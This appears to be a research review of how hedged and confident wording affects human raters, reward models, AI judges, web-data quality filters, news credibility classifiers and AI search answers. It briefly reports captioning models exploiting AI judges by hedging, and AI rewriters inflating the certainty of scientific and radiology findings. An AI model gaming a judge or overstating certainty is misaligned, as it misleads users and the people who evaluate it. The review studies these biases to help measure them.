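Studies of human raters seem to contradict each other, in large part because researchers gave people different tasks and different material to check. People avoided hedged answers in one study, overlooked errors in assertive answers in another, and ignored hedges in a third.

| Study | Task | What raters could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, training data | Choose the better of two texts | Varied between datasets | Hedged texts chosen 9% less often than plain ones |
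| Hosking and colleagues | Mark errors, or rate quality from 1 to 5 | Wikipedia and Google, for those marking errors | Few errors found in assertive answers |
| Lee and colleagues | Decide whether an answer is correct | A reference answer | Almost no effect of hedges |

In the training data, raters disliked hedges but did not favor boosters. Boosters appeared slightly more often in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and raters preferred plain texts to boosted ones by about the same margin as they preferred them to hedged ones. This matches the high scores that the OpenAssistant model gave to plain openings. A chatbot trained on such preferences would probably state claims flatly rather than add "definitely" to them. Readers rely on flat claims about as much as on boosted ones, so the effect on them may be similar.

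The raters might have disliked hedged texts because those texts were worse in other ways. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of tone more directly. The researchers had language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the models to respond normally, cautiously and uncertainly, or with authority. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, a second rated their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers also checked a sample themselves.

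| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles by number of errors in the reverse of the researchers' order. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most, even though they had been told to look facts up. A reward model trained on such judgments would learn to score assertive answers as more accurate.

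The researchers' percentages are rough because they rest on only about 60 answers per style. The researchers were also not blind to their hypothesis about tone. The cautious answers differed in content as well. They tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes, and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% of the normal answers. The table leaves out refusals.

Assertiveness also correlated strongly with ratings of overall quality (0.68). This correlation doesn't establish which causes which, since a good answer may sound assertive because it is complete and clear. In a separate analysis, factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals did. When raters give little weight to facts, tone can influence their ratings more.

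Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, gave people a much narrower task. Nine people judged whether 100 answers were correct by comparing each with a reference answer. Three saw the answers without markers, three saw them with boosters and three saw them with hedges. Accuracy was 87.3% for plain and boosted answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, a difference of one judgment in the 300 made for each version. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of a few points, but it does rule out anything like the drops that Fein and colleagues found in reward models.

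In Sah, Moore and MacCoun's experiment, confidence swayed people until they learned how accurate the advice had been. Similarly, a rater with an answer key doesn't need tone as a clue to accuracy. Most raters who supply preferences have no key, and they are asked which answer is better, which covers more than accuracy. They might reasonably prefer the unhedged version of two equally correct answers because it is shorter and easier to use.

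People can also learn to interpret hedges well when they lose points for mistakes. In later versions of the trivia game with the AI helper Marvin, Zhou and colleagues gave players a point for relying on a right answer, took one away for relying on a wrong answer, and told them the result after each of 50 rounds. When Marvin's stated confidence matched its accuracy, players made the right decision 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on nearly every confidently worded answer and almost no hedged ones.

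Other players saw five wrong answers that contained boosters in the first 20 rounds. In the later rounds, when the markers were accurate again, they still decided correctly only 86% of the time. Players who had seen five correct answers that contained hedges did worse at first but recovered to 98%. In this game, false confidence did more lasting damage than needless doubt. A choice between two answers at a single moment doesn't record that difference, so a reward model trained on such choices can't learn it.

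### AI judges with and without an answer key

AI judges increasingly replace human raters because they cost less. Lee and colleagues gave five AI judges the same kind of task as the human raters, with the reference answer included. Four of the five marked hedged answers down, even though they could check correctness against the reference answer without relying on hedges.

The table shows how often each judge accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written, before and after the researchers added hedges.

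| AI judge | Plain | Hedged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | −47.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | −19.0 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | −5.2 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | −3.0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | +2.0 points |

GPT-4o's drop was only 6.6 points on correct answers from another chatbot, so the bias depends on the text as well as the judge. Some of the added hedges were also strong. One example includes "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which comes close to declining to answer, and a strict judge might treat it as a refusal. But the human raters accepted answers with hedges from the same set.

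In another test, the judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, without a reference answer. Hedging only the correct response lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%. Adding boosters to the correct response lowered accuracy less, so the judges preferred plain wording to boosted wording and boosted wording to hedged wording, as the OpenAssistant reward model had. Changing the judges' instructions reduced these effects somewhat but didn't eliminate them.

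A bias against hedging can reverse a comparison between chatbots. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, those answers won only 22.8% of the time. A developer who used this judge to choose between the two would pick the weaker model because the better one's answers were hedged. The judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

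Job interview answers can't be checked against an answer key, and a hedge in one may simply be polite. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) paired each of 100 interview questions with two answers of equivalent content, one of which included phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". They chose hedges meant to suggest a way of speaking rather than a lack of knowledge. Seven language models then rated simulated ten-question interviews on a five-point scale and decided whether each candidate should advance.

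Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61, about 20% lower. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 25.6%, which is close to how much higher the confident average was than the hedged one. Every model scored the hedged answers lower, and candidates who hedged were more often rejected or advanced with reservations.

The models' explanations suggest that hedges affected how they judged content as well as style. Llama 70B credited the candidate with at least a basic understanding of the technical material in 7 of 11 confident interviews but only 2 of 11 hedged ones, although the material was the same. It praised the clarity of 8 confident interviews and no hedged ones. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its score, but the scores also favored the confident interviews.

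The models treated a polite "I think" as a sign of ignorance, as people who consider hedge words too ambiguous to score would predict. Kharchenko and colleagues worry that such scoring could put women at a disadvantage, citing research in which female interviewees used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.3. That difference is small, so any disadvantage for women as a group would probably be much smaller than the score gap between the two sets of answers, whose wording differed far more. The simulation covered only software jobs, and the models were smaller than many that companies use.

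### Training that increased hedging

An AI judge can favor hedges too. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) examined a widely used dataset in which GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, had rated answers to questions about images. To control for length, they compared only pairs of answers whose word counts were within 15% of each other. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Phrases like "appears to be" showed one of the largest differences.

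The researchers then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, directly on the judge's preferences, without a separate reward model. After training, the model produced 2.3 times as many hedges across three sets of test questions. The share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 79% to 98% on one set and from 11% to 55% on another.

Training again turned a modest preference into a strong tendency, this time toward hedging. About 61% of the answers the judge preferred contained at least one hedge, compared with 56% of those it rejected. The preferred answers may also have had other features that led the model to hedge, such as more speculation about what people in the picture were doing.

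Liang and colleagues also tested three newer judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, on 96 answers. They rewrote each answer to sound more hedged and elaborate without changing its claims about the image. All three judges scored the rewritten answers higher, by about 0.2 points on average, and flagged one to three fewer of them for invented details. But the rewriting also added an opening phrase about the visual information and a sentence of filler, so these differences can't be attributed to hedging alone.

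The preference probably reversed because the tasks differ. Judges of image descriptions look for invented details, and "there appears to be a dog" is a safer claim than "there is a dog". Judges of trivia or exam answers look for the right answer, and a hedge can suggest that the writer doesn't know it. *ClaimDiff-RL* explicitly penalizes hedging because captioning models can exploit the first kind of judge by hedging. Developers therefore can't assume that every reward model or AI judge penalizes hedging, and have to measure it for their task.

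### From scores on answers to the choice of sources

All of these studies measured either the scores given to answers or the behavior of models trained on those scores. They show how a chatbot could learn to sound more certain than it should, but not that any filter has removed hedged sources from an evidence pool. Such filtering is plausible, since Fein and colleagues note that developers also use reward models to filter data. However, the score for a one-line answer that begins "I'm not entirely sure" may not predict the score for a ten-page article that contains the word "may" 40 times.

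The effect on selection would depend on how large the penalty is compared with other differences in score between documents. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a filter keeps the top 10%. If hedging lowers a document's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, its chance of selection falls from 10% to about 8%. If hedging lowers the score by a full standard deviation, the chance falls to about 1%. Win rates between paired answers can't distinguish these cases, because a model can score the unhedged version higher 99% of the time by a tiny margin.

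To measure the effect on sources, researchers would need to run real documents through a filter that developers use, once as written and once with the hedges removed, and count how many cross the threshold. They would also need to know which claims in those documents were true, to compare how far confidence exceeds accuracy in the hedged and unhedged claims.

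## Whether quality and credibility classifiers mark down hedged text

Quality classifiers score whole documents and can discard most of a web crawl, so a hedging penalty in one of them would affect which sources a model learns from. No published study seems to have tested for such a penalty. Several studies have found that these classifiers respond to style as well as content, so a penalty is possible but not established. The closest evidence on credibility classifiers comes from studies of wording in reliable and unreliable news, and their results conflict.

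### How FineWeb-Edu selects pages

FineWeb is a public collection of web text with about 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. FineWeb-Edu contains the 1.3 trillion tokens left after a classifier removed pages with little educational value. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the classifier works.

The developers first had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, grade 460,000 random pages on a scale from 0 to 5. A page gets its first point for containing some basic information on an educational topic. It gets a third point if it is coherent and introduces concepts from school curricula, and a fifth point if it is outstanding material for teaching children. The developers told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge because they didn't want it to favor highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

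Grading every page this way would have cost too much, so the developers trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades. It turns a page into a list of numbers and uses a linear formula to convert the list into a score. They fitted the formula to 410,000 of the graded pages and checked it on the other 50,000. Then they scored all of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number and kept the pages with a score of 3 or higher.

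Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* reproduces Llama's grades imperfectly. Its documentation reports results for 46,867 pages that were not used in training. Llama had graded 4,339 of them 3 or higher. The classifier kept 2,679 of those, or 62%, along with 834 pages that Llama had graded lower. A bias against hedges could therefore come from Llama's grades or from the classifier's errors.

FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions don't mention hedges. They do favor pages that resemble textbooks, which contain relatively few hedges, so the selected pages could be less hedged than the rest of the web. But models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted academic papers better than models trained on unfiltered FineWeb, which suggests that the filter increased the share of academic writing despite the instructions. Hugging Face also warns that the classifier may favor "academic looking content" at the higher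 scores. Since academic prose contains many hedges, the selected pages could be either more or less hedged overall.

Filtering improved the models' test results, with accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rising from 46% to 57%. The developers chose the threshold of 3 by comparing results on such tests, which would not reveal an increase in overconfidence.

### Conversational examples in DCLM

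DCLM, a dataset introduced in *DataComp-LM* (2024), uses a classifier that learns from examples of good text instead of grades. Its developers trained the classifier to distinguish about 200,000 good examples from the same number of random web pages, then kept the 10% of documents it scored highest. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Using these examples instead of Wikipedia raised the average benchmark score from 35.7 to 41.0.

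FineWeb-Edu and DCLM represent different ideas of quality, though *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that both filters remove about 90% of the data. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes FineWeb-Edu as educational and DCLM as more diverse and conversational. In its tests, models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam questions, while those trained on DCLM did better on common-sense questions.

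A classifier like DCLM's may penalize or reward a hedge, depending on how often the hedge appears in the good examples compared with random web pages. Suppose "may" appears twice per 1,000 words in the good examples and three times in random pages. In a simple classifier that counts words, each "may" multiplies the odds that a page is good by 2/3, so five of them cut the odds to about 13% of their original value. If the rates were reversed, each "may" would raise the odds by 50%. DCLM's classifier averages over the words on a page, which weakens the effect of any one word, but the direction of the effect depends on the same comparison.

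*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) provides partial evidence about the good examples. The study counted epistemic markers in 10,000 entries from each of four instruction datasets, including OpenHermes 2.5. Boosters outnumbered hedges there, although most of the markers were ambiguous. A classifier trained on such text might learn to favor boosters, but only if boosters are less common in the random web pages, which the study didn't compare with OpenHermes.

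An older classifier, the quality filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, could penalize some hedges indirectly. It compared web pages with books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter and applied it to 10,000 opinion pieces from US high school newspapers. Pieces that contained words such as "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for topic and length. "I think" and "I suppose" both contain "I", so adding one of them to an otherwise impersonal article would probably lower its score. Topic mattered much more, with articles about the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than articles about food.

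Gururangan and colleagues also compared the quality scores of about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable with those of 7,700 articles from unreliable outlets, and found no significant difference. A page can therefore get a high score from this kind of filter without coming from an accurate source.

### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) test the effect of style most directly in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping every fact, adding none and staying within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

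| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Documents that passed only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | About 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | About 5% |

The last column uses the threshold of 3. The paper's abstract gives 7% for FineWeb-Edu instead of 6%. When the researchers sorted documents into 26 subject areas, the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every one.

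In one example, rewriting a review of a cup of tea raised its score from 0.52 to 2.76, enough to pass after rounding. The reviewer had written "I think" before suggesting that chocolate chips at the bottom of the cup made the last sips sweeter, and the rewrite stated this as fact. But the rewrite also added a heading, replaced "I" with "the user" and removed a chatty opening, so the increase can't be attributed to the missing hedge. In another example, a blog post about haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79 without losing a hedged factual claim, so changes of style other than removing hedges can evidently raise a score a lot.

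Part of this sensitivity may come from Llama 3.1, the language model that supplied the grades. Three people graded each of 100 documents using the same instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary pages.

### What quality filters remove

A classifier that compares good examples with web pages doesn't simply choose the pages most like the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind gives each page the score

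score = *G* / (*G* + *W*)

where *G* is how common such a page is among the good examples and *W* is how common it is on the web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 10% of both collections. It scores 0.5. A second kind makes up only 1% of the good examples but 0.1% of the web, and it scores 0.91. The filter prefers the second kind, although the first is ten times as common among the good examples.

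The team trained small language models on increasingly strict selections of web text. Stricter filtering usually improved the models' answers to science questions. But with some sets of good examples, models trained on the most strictly filtered text were worse at predicting those examples than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad data.

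If most of the discarded text is spam, broken formatting and repeated menus, then little of it is careful but tentative writing. But a filter that keeps only a tenth of the web must also discard many ordinary pages, and hedges could affect which of those it keeps.

The same study found that a classifier can learn an irrelevant feature. One set of good examples, OpenOrca, contained shorter documents than the web sample, and the classifier learned to score short documents higher. Changing the selection of OpenOrca documents didn't remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the web documents. A classifier could similarly learn to penalize hedging if its good examples contained fewer hedges than the web pages, even if hedging had nothing to do with quality.

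### A test with paired documents

A classifier's sensitivity to Wikipedia style, pronouns or length doesn't show whether it penalizes hedging. Testing that would require comparing real documents with and without their hedges, as suggested earlier.

Researchers could find most of the hedges with a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list that includes "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "probably", "unclear" and any word beginning with "seem" or "appear". The paper doesn't count a match if a negative such as "not" or "never" is among the three words before it. The list was designed for models' explanations of moral judgments, so a test on web pages would need further checks. For example, "the disease appeared in 1998" contains a match but no hedge.

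Any editing might change the score, so each document would also need a control version with the same number of neutral word changes. Researchers could add hedges to unhedged documents to see whether the effect is equal and opposite to that of removing them. Comparing results across fields and genres would show whether the classifier penalizes "may" in a physics article as much as in a health blog.

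The edits would have to be near the beginning of each document. The model underlying the FineWeb-Edu classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, and Hugging Face's sample code cuts off anything longer. With that code, hedges in the abstract of a long research article could affect its score, but hedges in the discussion section could not.

Even a small average effect could matter because many pages score close to the threshold. Of the 46,867 pages in Hugging Face's table, 3,513 passed, nearly all with a rounded score of 3, and another 11,144 had a rounded score of 2. If the density of scores at the cutoff lies between the averages for those two groups, raising every score by 0.1 would make about 300 to 1,100 more pages pass, an increase of 9% to 32%.

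### Hedges in unreliable news

A link between hedging and unreliable sources could affect credibility classifiers more directly than quality classifiers. Rashkin, Choi and colleagues (2017) found such a link in news in *Truth of Varying Shades*. They compared about 14,000 articles from news agencies and newspapers, including the Associated Press and the New York Times, with about 60,000 from seven unreliable sites that published satire, hoaxes or propaganda.

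The unreliable articles had 19% more hedges than the trusted ones and 16% fewer assertive words, such as "guaranteed". The researchers suggest that trusted sources describe events less vaguely. They also cite a theory from psychology that deceivers express more uncertainty.

Differences in article length may explain some or all of the difference in hedges. The paper reports average counts per article and doesn't mention adjusting them for length. The unreliable articles averaged about 724 words and the trusted ones 541. If the counts are unadjusted, the unreliable articles had about 11% fewer hedges per word, and their shortage of assertive words was larger per word than per article.

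The list of hedges also includes words that attribute a claim to someone else. The paper's example of a hedge in unreliable news is "claims", in a sentence about a claim on the Communist Party USA website. Such a word may signal the writer's doubt, but it also shows readers where the information came from.

A classifier trained on this collection could still learn to treat hedged text as unreliable. It would learn a weight for each word, and words more common in the unreliable articles would make an article more likely to be classified as unreliable. Even a ratio of 1.19 can have a large effect, because a simple word-counting classifier would multiply the odds that a text is unreliable by 1.19 for each additional hedge. If a news report has five hedges and a scientific article of the same length has 15, the ten extra hedges would multiply the odds by about 5.7, even if the scientific article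 is sound.

Rashkin and colleagues trained a classifier on words and short phrases to sort articles into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed articles and false alarms and reaches 1 for perfect sorting, was .91 on new articles from the sources it had trained on but .65 on articles from other sources. Random guessing scored .26. Much of what the classifier had learned was therefore specific to particular publishers. Its strongest signs of trusted news included "washington" and "on monday", which are typical of news agency reports. The strongest signs of satire included "reportedly", an epistemic marker, but the paper doesn't list ordinary hedges such as "may" among the strongest signs.

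Wording was a weaker guide to whether individual statements were true. The team also trained models to classify statements by politicians and other public figures as mostly true or mostly false, using ratings from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best model reached an F1 of .56, compared with .39 for always choosing the more common category.

A rule learned from news agencies probably doesn't suit science. News reports often describe events that someone witnessed or announced, such as a resignation, so a hedge may mean that the reporter couldn't confirm what happened. But a hedge may be the accurate way to describe a scientific result, since scientific articles often infer causes from limited data. A classifier that ignored this difference could rank "X prevents Y" above "X may reduce the risk of Y" on medical pages, where the stronger claim is often the less credible one.

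### Later studies of news and social media

Later research doesn't support a general rule that unreliable text hedges more. *Written and spoken corpus of real and fake social media postings* (Ng, Ng and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,161 real posts about COVID-19 with 888 fake ones, and also examined 200 TikTok videos. The fake material was more assertive in both collections, the reverse of the pattern in Rashkin's news articles. But the sources differed here too, with nearly all the real posts coming from Twitter, mostly from official accounts, and most of the fake ones from Facebook. Part of the difference in assertiveness may therefore reflect who was posting and where.

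Francis (2024), in *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics*, examined 41,172 articles on the economy, entertainment, health, science and sports. Verbs such as "say" and "claim" were much more common in credible than in non-credible news about the economy and health, the opposite of what one would expect if "claims" were a reliable warning sign. Words that add emphasis were more common in credible news about health, science and sports, although earlier studies had linked similar words to unreliable news.

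Hedges are not among the main differences Francis reports. The paper does cite a study of Russian troll accounts during the 2016 US election that linked hedges and modal verbs, such as "may", to deception. Francis concludes that the signs of unreliable news vary too much between topics for a single classifier to work well on all of them. A developer who used hedging as a signal would have to check what it indicates for each topic and kind of source.

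### Detecting speculation in biomedical papers

Researchers in biomedical text mining also built classifiers to find hedged sentences, but their purpose was to keep guesses from being recorded as facts. Their programs extract claims from papers and fill databases with entries such as "protein A activates gene B". A program that ignores the "may" in "protein A may activate gene B" would record that same entry.

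The BioScope corpus, released in 2008 to help with this problem, contains more than 20,000 sentences from clinical reports, biology papers and abstracts. Annotators marked each word that signals speculation or negation and the part of the sentence it applies to. In the CoNLL-2010 shared task, research teams competed to build systems that find uncertain sentences in biology articles and Wikipedia. A second task was to mark which words each hedge covered.

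Marking the words a hedge covers makes it possible to keep the rest of the sentence. In "A binds to DNA and may activate B", the hedge applies only to the second claim. A filter that deleted the whole sentence would also lose the unhedged first claim.

A developer can separate speculation from fact by deleting speculative claims or by labeling them. Suppose a database draws on 100 unhedged claims, 90% of them true, and 100 speculative ones, 60% of them true, and that readers give unlabeled entries a 90% chance of being true. If the program that builds the database ignores the hedges, only 75% of the entries are true, so readers are overconfident by 15 percentage points. Deleting the speculative claims removes this overconfidence but also discards 60 true claims. Labeling the speculative claims as 60% likely also removes it, while keeping all the claims in the database.

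Deleting hedged text makes more sense for a database of established facts than for a language model's training data, because a database entry has no hedge unless someone adds a label, while a web page keeps its author's hedges.

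## How AI search and rewriting treat hedged sources

AI search can make evidence sound more certain in two ways. The system can rely on assertive pages instead of tentative ones, or it can use a tentative page and drop the hedges. Suppose a search finds one page with the sentence "X causes Y" and another with "X may cause Y". If the answer is "X causes Y", a reader can't tell whether the system left out the second page or removed its hedge. Developers need to know which happened, because changing how the system ranks pages won't stop it from deleting hedges.

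### How much of each source reaches the answer

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, examined which sources AI systems select and how they word their answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, with and without web search. They also collected Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results, and answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

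To measure choice, the researchers split the answers to 1,100 of the queries into single factual statements, about 16 per answer. They cut each cited page into overlapping blocks of about 100 words and used a smaller language model to estimate the probability that each block implied each statement. A page's coverage is its highest block probability for each statement, averaged over all the statements in the answer. Suppose an answer makes two statements and cites two pages. If page A's highest probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, its coverage is 0.8. If page B's are 0.5 and 0.3, its coverage is 0.4. The average coverage of the two pages is 0.6, so A is over-represented by 20 points and B is under-represented by 20.

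AI Overviews and GPT-4o-mini's answers with search both over-represented pages with certainty words, such as "always" and "definitely", and pages with causal words, such as "because" and "therefore". Coverage of pages with causal words departed from even coverage by about 7 points on average. Highly subjective pages were under-represented by 2 to 3 points. The main results don't include a figure for pages with many tentative words, which would be the most direct evidence of a hedging penalty.

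Page length may explain part of the pattern. Because coverage uses only the best block, a long page has more chances to match. If every block had an independent 10% chance of implying a statement, a page with two blocks would match 19% of the time and a page with 20 blocks 88% of the time. Pages under 200 words were under-represented by 13 to 18 points, and the gap almost disappeared when Huang and colleagues averaged over a page's blocks instead of taking the best one. Long pages are also more likely to contain a "because" or a "definitely".

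The coverage measure may also fail to distinguish ignoring a page from rewriting its claims. If a system takes a claim from a hedged page and drops the hedge, the page will get a low coverage score because "X may cause Y" doesn't imply "X causes Y". So even if researchers found low coverage for hedged pages, it would be hard to interpret.

### Tentative words in answers

Huang and colleagues also counted tentative and certainty words using LIWC, the word lists that Herzenstein's team used to study replication.

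| System | Average words per answer | Tentative words | Certainty words | Ratio of certainty to tentative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without search | 87 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini with search | 140 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.49 |
| Google AI Overviews | 83 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.49 |

Tentative words were 40% less frequent in GPT-4o-mini's answers with search, and 60% less frequent in AI Overviews, than in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search. Certainty words also fell, by about 30% and 50% respectively, although the paper's abstract describes confidence language as preserved. The ratio of certainty words to tentative words rose because tentative words fell more. In Perplexity's answers, 2.2% of words were tentative, only about 13% below the rate for GPT-4o-mini without search.

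GPT-4o-mini's share of tentative words drops with search mostly because its answers get longer. An 87-word answer without search, at 2.5% tentative words, contains about 2.2 of them, and a 140-word answer with search, at 1.5%, contains about 2.1. AI Overviews contain fewer, about 0.8 per answer, but they come from a Gemini model, so the difference may have nothing to do with search.

These comparisons are between answers with and without search, so they don't show that any system removed hedges from its sources. A model that has just looked up the date of a treaty has less reason to hedge than one answering from memory, so some of the decline may be appropriate. Huang and colleagues describe their study as correlational and draw no conclusion about causes.

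### Whether models prefer confident evidence

A more direct test is to change how confident a page sounds and see whether a model is more likely to follow it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) did this in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, using disputed yes-or-no questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They collected passages from real web pages on both sides, gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and told it to answer only from those passages. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

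The researchers then had another model edit the "yes" passages. One edit made every sentence "clear and unambiguous" and the whole passage extremely confident. Others added scientific references or a more objective tone. As a control, they added only "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the style edits had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Edits that made a passage more relevant to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when they only added an opening line that repeated the question.

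Of the studies of source choice discussed here, this one by Wan and colleagues comes closest to testing hedging, and its result is evidence against a general preference for confident sources. However, the confidence edit could change much more than hedges. The models were early ones, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, and could answer only "yes" or "no", so they could not pass a hedge on. The study also kept only pages on which two models agreed on the page's position, which probably excluded pages too tentative to have one.

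One of the relevance edits added a single sentence that made the passage's answer obvious, such as a statement that making a bottle of water takes more water than the bottle holds. This raised the win rate, but the added sentence was both relevant and unhedged, so the result doesn't separate the effect of relevance from that of confidence. Models may therefore favor passages that give a direct answer, even if a confident tone elsewhere doesn't help. A page that answers "possibly, in some groups" could then lose to one that answers "yes."

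### What earns a citation or a recommendation

A search system has to find a page before a model can weigh it. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, analyzed about 468,000 citations in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to commercial questions, mostly about US home internet service. They compared pages from the same website so that a site's popularity wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of its pages' features. A page whose best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation more closely had 15.5% more citations.

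Page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site. Whether ChatGPT's own search retrieved a page explained 32%, and ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had retrieved. A hedging penalty could therefore have its largest effect at retrieval, before the model reads any pages. However, none of the fourteen page features measures hedging, and questions about broadband prices seldom call for tentative answers.

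The study does show how a test of hedging could go wrong. When Chen and Koudas compared pages across websites, those with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations. When they compared pages within the same website, those with the block had 3.4% fewer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sites that used such blocks were cited more for other reasons. If medical journals hedge more than health blogs and search engines cite the journals less, the cause could likewise be paywalls or technical vocabulary rather than hedging. A fair test would compare hedged and unhedged pages on the same site.

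A citation also doesn't show how much a page contributed to the answer. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) scored each cited page's influence by how often and how early the answer refers to it, how many of the answer's paragraphs it appears in, and how much wording the two share. ChatGPT cited about 7 sources per prompt and Perplexity about 16, but a cited page's average influence score was 0.27 in ChatGPT and 0.06 in Perplexity. Influential pages more often contained definitions, numbers, comparisons and step-by-step instructions. The study is descriptive and reports no result for hedging.

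Measuring shared wording could help show why a hedged page scored low on coverage. An answer that changes "may cause" to "causes" still shares most of its words with the source, so if the page scored high on shared wording, the system probably used it and strengthened its claims. If the page scored low on both measures, the system probably ignored it.

Models that recommend research papers respond to signs of prestige. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, asked eight models to pick the best of ten papers for each of 250 research questions. They then swapped author records, venues and citation counts between prestigious and obscure papers, leaving every title and abstract unchanged. The models' picks changed 39.2% of the time overall, ranging from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for a small Llama model.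 Some of these changes may be random, since models at default settings can answer the same prompt differently. But when the researchers gave middling papers inflated credentials, 68.2% of the changed picks went to a paper with more authority.

This experiment can't show whether hedging matters, because the abstracts stayed the same. Testing that would require varying only the hedges in the abstract while keeping the authors, venue and citation count fixed. It would also require running each unchanged prompt twice to measure how often picks change by chance.

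### Certainty distortion

The evidence on rewriting is more direct, because researchers can compare each rewritten text with its source. Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion with a function *c* that gives the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1:

difference = *c*(rewritten text) − *c*(original text)

A positive difference means rewriting made the text sound surer, and a negative one means rewriting made it sound less sure. The distortion rate is the share of texts with a nonzero difference.

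No one can measure *c* directly from a text, so the researchers had an AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two versions without being told which was the original. The judge made each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties. They checked the judge against 129 people on 240 pairs. People agreed only weakly with one another, and the judge's correlation with the consensus (0.47) was higher than the average person's (0.34). The rates below are therefore rough, though better than one person's opinion would be.

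Five models rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, as a plain paraphrase or in the style of *The New York Times*. They also rewrote 800 sentences from radiology reports, as a paraphrase or in simple language for a patient.

| Model | Average distortion rate | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 30.0% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.5% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
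| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.7% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Three of the five models tended to raise certainty in both science and radiology. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced between raising and lowering it on science and leaned more toward raising it on radiology, while Llama lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it.

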